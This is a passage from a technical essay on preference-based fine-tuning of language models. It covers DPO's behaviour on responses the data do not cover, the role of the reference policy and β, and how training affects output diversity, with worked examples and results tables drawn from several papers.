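*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies both kinds of feedback for IPO. Sampling from the current policy can sharpen IPO's target even when the reference is fixed. Suppose two responses have rewards of 2 and 1. Against a poor opponent with a reward of −3, they win 99% and 98% of the time, so IPO hardly distinguishes them. Against an opponent with a reward of 1, they win 73% and 50% of the time. As the policy improves, its samples become stronger opponents, and the gap between the win rates of good responses widens.

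The paper proves that when preferences follow a strict and consistent ranking and the latest policy always becomes the reference, the policy converges to the top-ranked response and its entropy falls to zero. Keeping part of the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come arbitrarily close to collapse if the updates are strong enough or the reference follows the policy closely enough. A larger share of on-policy sampling also moves the policy toward collapse.

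The paper tests this by simulating the updates on preference tables. Each table covers four responses and is built from ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset of human feedback. In the 4,924 tables with a consistent ranking, the policy's entropy after 3,000 rounds fell to nearly zero as the reference followed the policy more closely, or as the product of update strength and on-policy share grew. In another 118 tables the preferences formed cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, and strong feedback often made the policy oscillate instead. The simulation measures concentration directly, but it applies exact updates to only four probabilities. A neural network shares parameters between responses and trains for far fewer rounds, so it may behave differently.

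## What happens to responses the data does not cover

Results about which policy DPO learns usually assume that every response has some chance of appearing in a pair. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, often two, and omit nearly everything else the model could write. DPO's loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two responses' probabilities in each pair, so policies with the same ratios have the same loss even if they assign different probabilities to the missing responses.

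Suppose the data for the running example compare A with B as often as we like but never include C. At $\beta = 1$, the loss is lowest when B is 1.36 times as likely as A. All of these policies meet that condition exactly:

| Policy | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers C | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0 | infinite | 0.18 |
| One logit per response, trained from the reference | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
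| Tilted target | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly always answers C | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 3.42 | 1.75 |

More labels for the same responses can't distinguish these policies, and minimizing the loss doesn't bound the forward or reverse KL divergence between the policy and the target. The probability that training gives C, which the data does not cover, depends on the starting point, the optimizer and the parameters that C shares with other responses.

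With one logit per response, C's logit never changes. At $\beta = 1$, C stays close to its reference probability. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's logit rises so far that C ends up with 0.2%, although the target gives it 25%. This would happen whether C were the best response or the worst. C's low probability comes from a missing comparison, though it could look like mode-seeking to someone who sees only the finished model.

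### Two coverage conditions

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use two conditions to describe how well data cover the responses a policy might give. They take the pairs to be samples from the reference policy. Global coverage requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that, for every policy $\pi$ in the class,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

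Local KL-ball coverage requires a bound only for policies near the reference:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon} \quad \text{whenever} \quad \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

In the running example, the policy that always answers C has the largest ratio, so $C_{\text{glo}} = 1/0.1 = 10$. Policies with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the reference can give C a probability of at most about 0.26, so $C_{0.1} \approx 2.6$.

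A softmax gives every response some probability, so both constants are finite for a language model, but they can be far too large to be useful. If the class includes every policy, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least the number of possible responses. Song and colleagues point out that local coverage has a milder version of this problem, because a small KL divergence allows very large probability ratios on rare responses. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred multiplies it by ten million but can produce a KL divergence of only 0.15. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small.

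### A policy that fits the data and still fails

For their negative result, Song and colleagues assume that DPO's implicit rewards, with the normalizing constant included, match the true rewards on reference samples up to a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. This is a better fit than DPO's loss can guarantee. Earlier counterexamples needed either judges who are always certain or arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward, but theirs needs neither.

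There are three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. The target then never produces the third. Take the target and lower the implicit rewards of both covered responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and what they lose has to go to the third response:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

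The reference policy gives $y_3$ no probability, so the reverse KL to the reference is infinite and the regularized reward is $-\infty$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $y_3$ gets 10% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and 63% at $\beta = 0.1$. Both covered responses lose the same amount of implicit reward, so the margin between them doesn't change and the DPO loss is at its minimum. Song and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO.

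For a language model, the loss in regularized reward is finite. If $y_3$ has a reference probability of one in a billion and the other two responses have equal rewards, giving $y_3$ a probability of 63% produces a KL divergence of about 12. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the regularized reward by about 1.2, in addition to any loss from $y_3$ being a bad response.

Responses that are rare in the data cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. Suppose all true rewards are equal, so that the target is the reference policy, and one response has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a policy's implicit reward is 10 too high for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error is only 0.01, and the expected DPO loss on pairs sampled from the reference policy is less than 0.001 above its minimum. But at $\beta = 0.1$, this policy gives almost all its probability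 to the rare response. Its forward KL from the target is about 91 and its reverse KL about 9. Song and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that the forward KL from the reference to a DPO policy can be arbitrarily large.

### Why online reinforcement learning needs less

If global coverage holds, the same assumption about the fit does guarantee performance. Song and colleagues prove that

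$$J(\pi^{\ast}) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The proof first bounds the shortfall by the reward errors on one response drawn from $\pi^{\ast}$ and one from the DPO policy. The data limit these errors only on reference samples, and switching from reference samples to these responses increases the error bound by at most a factor of $C_{\text{glo}}$.

The analysis of RLHF replaces $C_{\text{glo}}$ with the local constant $C_\varepsilon$ at radius $2R'/\beta$, where $R'$ bounds the size of the learned rewards. An RLHF policy that reaches its optimum is the reference policy tilted by the learned reward, so no response can become more than $e^{2R'/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the reference policy never produces a response, neither does the RLHF policy, however wrong the reward model is about it. RLHF can enforce this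 limit because it samples from the current policy and measures the KL penalty on those samples. DPO applies its regularization only to responses in the data.

The separation between RLHF and DPO depends partly on the bound on rewards. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their counterexample would also apply to RLHF if the learned reward could be infinite. They consider a bound realistic for reward models because developers routinely clip or normalize the scores, but they see no equally natural bound for DPO's implicit reward.

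The guarantee for RLHF can also be very loose. With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the radius is 20. A policy within that radius could always give a response whose reference probability is $e^{-20}$, making it almost 500 million times as likely as under the reference. In the running example, no policy is further than 2.3 from the reference, so the two coverage conditions are identical at a radius of 20.

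Poor coverage explains only some of DPO's failures. In a three-response example from Gopalan and colleagues, DPO can reverse a preference even when the reference policy is uniform and every pair appears in the data.

### Adding an online penalty

The theory suggests a simple repair: keep DPO's loss and add the KL penalty that RLHF measures on the model's own samples. Song and colleagues call this hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It minimizes

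$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

estimating the second term from fresh responses. These responses need no labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a judge during training.

In the running example with only A–B pairs, even a very small $\lambda$ makes the solution unique and gives C a probability of about 0.11, close to its reference probability of 0.10 and below its target of 0.16. The penalty contains no information about C's reward, so it can only keep C near its reference probability.

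On TL;DR summarization, HyPO stayed closer to the reference policy and won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. These are averages over three runs:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviations were about 2.5 points. HyPO also kept the larger model closer to the reference than DPO did over five epochs of training. Its win rates are still below those of PPO.

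The general chat experiment trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also had a length penalty in this experiment that DPO lacked, so the online KL term may not explain all of HyPO's advantage. Sampling increased training time from 3 hours to 18.

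### When the data come from other models

An online penalty keeps the policy near the reference, which helps most if the data cover that region. With UltraFeedback they may not, because a pool of other models wrote the responses. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, therefore measure coverage against the distribution $\mu$ that produced the data. For a single prompt, their coefficient for a policy $\pi$ is

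$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

In the running example with reference pairs, this value is about 1.25 for the target and 10 for the policy that always answers C. DPO's guarantees depend on the largest such value over all policies. Barla and colleagues want a guarantee that depends only on the value for the policy we compare against, so that the trained policy does at least nearly as well as any policy the data cover well.

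PEPO splits the dataset into parts and trains a separate DPO-style adapter on each. Apart from a rescaling of each adapter's probabilities, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any adapter gives it. If one part of the data happens to make a response look good, a low probability from another adapter can still keep its final probability low. The proof of PEPO's guarantee assumes a model with a separate parameter for every prompt and response.

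In the PEPO experiments, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then fell clearly for every base model tested. Stopping at the lowest validation loss didn't select the best checkpoint. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off once the ensemble had two or three members. At its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when the base model was Llama and 87.2% when it was Mistral. The best competing method, which also penalizes responses the data cover poorly, won 70.7% and 82.8%.

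This fits the coverage explanation but doesn't isolate it, because each member also trains on fewer pairs and takes fewer steps per epoch, which could delay the decline by itself. The proof also doesn't account for generalization. Members that start from the same network may all make the same error on an unseen response, and then none of them would rule it out.

### When generalization helps and when it harms

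The data don't need to contain every response, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. When rewards are linear in a set of features, Song and colleagues require only that the covered responses vary enough to determine each feature's weight.

In the paper's example, three responses have features $(1, 0)$, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(0, 1)$, the reference policy is uniform, and the data compare only the first two. The rewards here are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) DPO learns from the first two responses that moving weight from the first feature to the second raises the reward, and it extends this to the third. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities become 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The second response usually wins in the data, but its probability correctly falls from 33% to about 1% because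 the third response has a higher reward. So a fall in the chosen response's probability doesn't always mean that training has gone wrong.

The dataset would be the same if the third response had a reward of −10, and DPO would still give it 99% probability. Extrapolation helps only if the pattern in the data continues outside the data. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three headings to two, and it went on to write 81, by which point the pattern no longer held.

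Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features, using 10,000 preference pairs that covered only half the responses. The best response was not in the data, but both DPO and online reinforcement learning made it more likely, while the chosen responses became less likely. When they removed the shared features and gave each of 500 responses its own parameter, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses regardless of their quality.

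The rise in the simulation must depend on the starting policy or the optimizer, because separate logits don't always produce it. Each DPO step adds as much to one logit as it subtracts from another, so the sum of the covered logits stays the same. If these logits all start equal, spreading them out can only increase the softmax's denominator, which lowers the probability of the unseen responses. Whether that probability rises or falls, DPO with separate logits can't distinguish good unseen responses from bad ones.

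A language model uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on some responses changes the probability of others. These changes don't always favor better responses, and the squeezing effect can move probability to whatever was already most likely under the model.

### A reference policy that ranks the pair wrongly

The reference policy also affects the result for pairs that are in the data. Under the target, the log-ratio of the chosen response to the rejected one is

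$$\log\frac{\pi^{\ast}(y_w)}{\pi^{\ast}(y_l)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, the target does too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if this never happens in the data. Otherwise, they say, DPO optimizes improvement over the reference policy instead of agreement with human preferences.

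The running example contradicts this. At $\beta = 1$, the target assigns 36% probability to the evasive answer A and only 16% to the better answer C, which violates the condition. Yet DPO and an unrestricted RLHF policy both reach that target with enough comparisons of every pair.

The error is in the proof that the condition is necessary. The proof raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's and shows that the DPO loss falls below its value at $\pi^{\ast}$. But it counts only the labels in which the better response wins. Under Bradley-Terry the worse response sometimes wins too, and including those labels puts the minimum back at $\pi^{\ast}$. If the better response always won, the same step would lower the loss whether or not the condition holds. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and colleagues derive the same optimal log-ratio for DPO as for RLHF.

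They found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct violates the condition for 45.5% of response pairs on UltraFeedback prompts at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average correction, $(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/\beta$, was only 0.20, which implies an average reward difference of 0.02. A Bradley-Terry judge with that difference would choose the better response 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably not on the scale the theory requires. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 47, much of which may come from differences in length, since longer responses usually have lower probabilities.

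*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a more practical problem, which it calls "premature satisfaction". DPO puts less weight on a pair as the policy improves on the reference, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. With a reference log-ratio of −47 and $\beta = 0.1$, training on the pair has almost stopped by the time the two responses are equally likely. Whether this is premature depends on the goal, because DPO's target may itself favour the rejected response.

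Yang and colleagues address it with constrained preference optimization (CPO), which requires a larger margin before the weight fades. To test it, they made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from part of the data, then trained on the rest. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Data used to worsen the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
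|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

With the original reference and an earlier judge, CPO led DPO by only 1.5 points, so the larger margin seems to help much more when the starting model is bad. The explanation given for CPO's advantage is less well supported. If DPO did worse because its target can be a negative log-ratio, raising negative reference log-ratios to zero should fix the problem. But doing this with the original model gave 23.86%, compared with 33.97% for CPO under the same judge.

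### How strong the reference should be

Lowering $\beta$ also lets training overcome a wrong ranking. In an early study of the question, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with different values. The last two columns show how often the implicit reward and the policy's own probability ranked the chosen response higher:

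| $\beta$ | AlpacaEval 2 score | Implicit reward | Policy probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | – | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 71.8% | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 74.4% | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 74.6% | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 75.1% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 76.6% | 70.4% |

The implicit reward was about equally accurate at every $\beta$, while the policy's ranking improved steadily as $\beta$ fell, as we would expect if the reference log-ratios dominate at $\beta = 0.1$. But the policy that ranked the pairs best wrote worse responses than any other trained model. Ranking accuracy measures only the pairs in the data, so it can improve while the responses the model writes get worse. With Tulu-2-7B, the best $\beta$ was 0.02, and the model degenerated at 0.005. A weaker constraint also drastically changed the probabilities of a few tokens. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-text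 token lost the most probability, and outputs became longer.

Removing the reference altogether didn't help. Liu and colleagues replaced the implicit reward with $\beta \log \pi(y)$, which amounts to tilting a uniform distribution over all possible texts. The best score was 12.84, and the average response was about twice as long as with DPO.

They also trained the same models with more capable models as the reference. Mistral-7B improved from 16.25 to 20.25 with a stronger Mistral model as its reference, but scored only 15.37 with Llama-3-70B. Tulu-2-7B, which builds on Llama 2, showed the opposite pattern. It scored 10.46 as its own reference, 11.17 with Llama-3-70B and 7.85 with the stronger Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference and the trained model need to be similar. One possible reason is that a new reference changes the target for every response, but the loss moves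 the policy towards that target only on the pairs in the data. The change has to generalize to all other responses, which may be easier between related models.

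## Whether models trained with DPO lose diversity, and what that shows

A model can give less varied answers after DPO even if the loss is not mode-seeking, because the target may be narrow. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the target has an entropy of 0.56, compared with 0.90 for the reference policy, so a policy that matched the target perfectly would still have over a third less entropy than the reference policy.

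All of the lost diversity comes from dropping the evasive answer A. B stays three times as likely as C, so a user who ignored evasive answers would see no change in diversity. To interpret a drop in diversity, we need to know whether the model stopped giving bad answers or narrowed its range of good ones.

### How narrow the target can be

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues show that when two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, the ratio of their probabilities under the target grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common in reinforcement learning, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward response about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, lowering $\beta$ does not make the rarer response more likely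 relative to the more common one.

When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, the target gives both the same probability at exactly one value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this with a policy over 100 tokens. Two good tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference policy were −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. By the formula for the target, the two tokens should be equally likely at $\beta = 0.25/1.90 \approx 0.13$, and the trained policies did switch from favoring the first token to favoring the second between $\beta = 0.15$ and $\beta = 0.10$. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, C would need a reward 0.11 higher than B's to be as likely as B.

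DPO has the same target, so these results apply to any DPO policy that reaches it. With DPO, the preferences also fix the scale of the rewards, because a preference probability $p$ corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(p/(1-p))$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this to show how strongly the target amplifies a majority:

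$$\frac{\pi^{\ast}(y)}{\pi^{\ast}(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the two ends of that range, the last factor is:

| Share of judgments for $y$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 1.5 | 55 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 520 million |
| 60% | 58 | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |
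| 80% | 1 million | $2 \times 10^{60}$ |

If 80% of people prefer one answer and the reference policy gives both the same probability, the target at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the minority's answer about once in a million samples. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that the target would nearly always produce the same one of two synonyms even if people had no strong preference between them. That depends on how weak the preference is, since an exact tie leaves the reference ratio unchanged and a 51% preference at $\beta = 0.1$ barely moves it.

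### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing expected reward, and argues that the penalty opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularization prevents mode collapse.

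That proof relies on a weak definition of collapse. It shows that every response keeps some probability if the reference policy gives it some. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, A keeps some probability, but a sample of 1,000 answers would have only a 7% chance of including it.

The other two accounts are easier to reconcile if we split the penalty into its parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) + H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

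The entropy $H(\pi)$ rewards a policy for spreading its probability, and the cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ penalizes it for giving responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. Without either term, an optimal policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, so the full penalty opposes concentration. But both terms share the coefficient $\beta$, and at a small $\beta$ the entropy term is too weak to offset even small differences in reward.

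### Experiments that change the target in reinforcement learning

GX-Chen and colleagues propose widening the target by changing the rewards, a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). MARA picks as an anchor a good response that has high probability under the reference policy, then adjusts the rewards of the other good responses so that the target gives them the same probability as the anchor. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, it would raise C's reward from 1 to 1.11, and B and C would each get half the probability.

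In one test, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL regularization, all but one run ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

But the narrow target can't fully explain the collapse. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. If the base model chose answer 1 in 80% of cases, the target would still give answer 2 a 20% probability. Runs that settled on 2 even moved against the base model's preference. When rewards are equal, only the KL penalty restores the balance between the two answers, and a weak penalty may do little to correct chance fluctuations in training.

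The results were more mixed when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended questions. These are the scores on held-out prompts, with the reward coming from a different reward model than the one used in training:

| Model | Reward | Distinct answers out of 10 | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
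| MARA, reverse KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement learning methods. MARA increased the number of distinct answers, although the standard errors were about 0.25. It did not recover the lost embedding diversity.

All of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they can't show how well DPO fits a narrow or wide target. They do show that low diversity after training is weak evidence about the loss, because it can persist even when the policy has enough freedom to match the target.

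The choice of penalty may still matter in practice. Li (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, reports that replacing the usual penalty in reinforcement learning with other divergences from the initial policy improved results on mathematics and database queries. Accuracy rose for a single attempt, and so did the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. This is consistent with the finding that forward and reverse penalties keep the same ratio between equally rewarded responses at the optimum. If training stops before the optimum, a forward penalty could protect rare answers better because it grows without bound as a response's probability approaches zero.

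### Diversity after each stage of post-training

Released chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning before DPO, and often reinforcement learning afterwards, so comparing a base model with the finished model can't isolate the effect of DPO. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the stages separately, using 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code and creative writing.

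For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers and calculated the average distance between sentence embeddings, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning. They also measured variety in wording, logical disagreement between answers, and the effective number of different answers. The table gives the change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Training route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
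|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think models reason before answering, Instruct models answer directly, and RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Only the Think and Instruct models were trained with DPO, and in both, supervised fine-tuning removed more diversity than DPO did. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL to its training data, which is supposed to be mass-covering, yet it caused the largest drop. The Think models' fine-tuning data came from only two teacher models, and Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop to how similar those teachers' answers were.

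DPO removed about 11% of the Think model's remaining diversity and 37% of the Instruct model's, though it slightly increased the Think model's diversity on three mathematics and code tasks. The loss function alone can't explain the difference between the models, but the comparison doesn't identify another single cause, because the two routes also used different preference data. The Instruct route added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. Its supervised stage also started from the Think model, so its −38% includes some recovery from an earlier collapse.

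Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to DPO's reverse KL objective, which they call "mode-seeking by construction". They argue that DPO's gradient is proportional to the gap in implicit reward between the two responses, so it is small when a narrow model finds both likely. But that reverse KL term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. It doesn't measure how training fits the model to the target. The gradient's weight also falls as the gap grows, rather than rising, and starts at one half for every pair. And the responses don't have to be near the model's mode, since the chosen responses for the Think model came from Qwen3 32B.

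A narrow target distribution could produce the same pattern, because fitting it exactly would remove more diversity from the Instruct model, as a mode-seeking fit would. If supervised training has already made most responses rare, the target can be narrow whatever the preferences are. If many responses are still likely, even small reward differences can concentrate the target on a few of them.

The reinforcement learning results are also hard to explain by the target alone. The Olmo 3 developers used no KL penalty in this stage, yet the Think models regained a little diversity and the RL-Zero models kept 93% of theirs. Training may have stopped well before the optimum, since the RL-Zero models answered only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model.

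### Lost errors and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate the removal of bad answers from the narrowing of good ones. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured diversity over all 16 answers and then over only the correct ones. The loss of diversity among correct answers was 83% of the total loss for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of coding problems and less than 10% for another.

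In the running example, the corresponding share would be zero, because B and C keep their ratio. Substantial narrowing among correct answers is therefore harder to explain if the target rewards them all equally. But human and AI judges also care about clarity, style and length, so two correct answers rarely have exactly equal rewards. These percentages cover all of post-training, so they don't measure how much of the narrowing happened during DPO.

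Whether diversity falls also depends on the metric. On creative writing prompts, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, meaning its stories became more similar in content. Both post-trained models won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model on this task, so the loss of embedding diversity came with a large gain in quality.

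### Two papers that change the entropy term

Slocum and colleagues and Omura and colleagues both give the entropy part of the KL penalty its own coefficient. The first group wanted more diverse output and called the method Soft Preference Learning (SPL). The second wanted sharper output and called theirs H-DPO. The two methods have the same loss. If $T$ is the entropy coefficient divided by the cross-entropy coefficient, the loss for a pair is

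$$-\log\sigma\left(T\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right),$$

and the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi^{\ast}(y)^{1/T}$. $T$ therefore works as a temperature for whole responses, and $T = 1$ is standard DPO. In the running example at $\beta = 0.1$, the targets are:

| $T$ | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
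| 1 (DPO) | 0.0001 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 0.0003 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.03 |

Unlike $\beta$, $T$ changes the ratio between equally good answers. At $T = 10$, the ratio of A to B is 28 to 72, close to the judge's preference of 27 to 73. Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation. Setting $T$ to 10 also brings back many evasive answers, and the researchers found that quality began to fall at high temperatures.

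They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's dialogue data with $\beta = 0.1$ and values of $T$ up to 11. They then compared SPL with raising the sampling temperature for each token, the usual way to get diverse output from a DPO model. SPL gave a better trade-off for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. At a token temperature of 1.4, DPO's stories began to include strings of non-words, while SPL's stories at $T = 2$ had similar diversity with much less damage.

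The extra diversity helped with hard problems. In a second experiment, they trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions per problem. On the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, SPL's best-of-128 accuracy was 10% higher than standard DPO's and 4% higher than DPO's with a raised token temperature. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but it made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions less accurate than before training. A higher $T$ reversed this without reducing accuracy.

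Omura and colleagues tested values of $T$ from 0.8 to 1.2 on a Mistral-7B model. Lower values reduced the entropy of the output and made the wording more repetitive. The fraction of distinct two-word sequences was 0.57 at $T = 0.8$, 0.63 at $T = 1$, and 0.69 at $T = 1.2$. At $T = 0.9$, average scores improved on all four benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.4 points, although the largest gain was within the margin of error.

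They also checked whether lowering $\beta$ would have the same effect, by comparing H-DPO at $T = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$ with standard DPO at $\beta = 0.009$. Both targets divide the reward by 0.009, so the only difference is that H-DPO also sharpens the reference policy, by raising its probabilities to the power $1/0.9$. H-DPO scored 29.6% on a coding benchmark and DPO 26.4%, and H-DPO also scored higher on the other three benchmarks. For this model, then, the benefit seems to come from favouring responses that were already likely under the reference policy. With Llama-3.2-1B, the results were mixed, and the coding score fell from 2.7% to 0.6%.

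Sharper training didn't always reduce useful diversity. When Omura and colleagues allowed many attempts at each mathematics problem, the model trained with $T = 0.8$ did best at a token temperature of 1, while standard DPO usually did best at 0.5. On coding problems with more than 100 attempts, training with $T = 1.1$ was better. Comparing models at a single sampling temperature can therefore miss much of the diversity they can produce.

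Together, the two papers show that changing the target can raise or lower diversity while the loss keeps its pairwise logistic form. This is good evidence that the target matters, but weaker evidence that standard DPO loses diversity only because of its target, since neither paper measured how closely the trained models matched their targets. Raising $T$ also lets a smaller change in the policy produce the same change in the margin. At $T = 2$, training on a pair fades after about half as much change in the log-ratio, which would also limit the damage from memorizing single labels.

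Omura and colleagues describe a lower $T$ as making DPO more mode-seeking. Their Gaussian example supports this for fitting a restricted distribution to the reference. In the language-model experiments, a lower $T$ changes the target, so even a model that fit the target perfectly would produce narrower output.

### A measurement that could separate the explanations

To separate a narrow target from a mode-seeking fit, an experiment needs a known reward and a target that researchers can compute or sample from. Problems with checkable answers provide both. Let the reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let $s$ be the reference policy's success rate on a prompt. Then

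$$Z = s\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - s.$$

To sample from the target, researchers can draw responses from the reference policy, keep every correct one and keep each incorrect one with probability $e^{-1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, they would keep about one incorrect response in 22,000. They can then estimate both divergences at every checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\ast}\Vert\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\ast}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} + \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] - \log Z,$$

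$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi^{\ast}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]}{\beta} + \log Z.$$

The preference labels should come from the same reward through the Bradley-Terry model, so that a correct response beats an incorrect one 73% of the time and two correct responses are equally likely to win. The target policy keeps correct responses in the same proportions to one another as the reference model does, so any loss of diversity among them would be a departure from the target.

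The running example at $\beta = 0.1$ shows what the two divergences could reveal. The restricted policy in the third row can raise B only by lowering C:

| Policy | A | B | C | Entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
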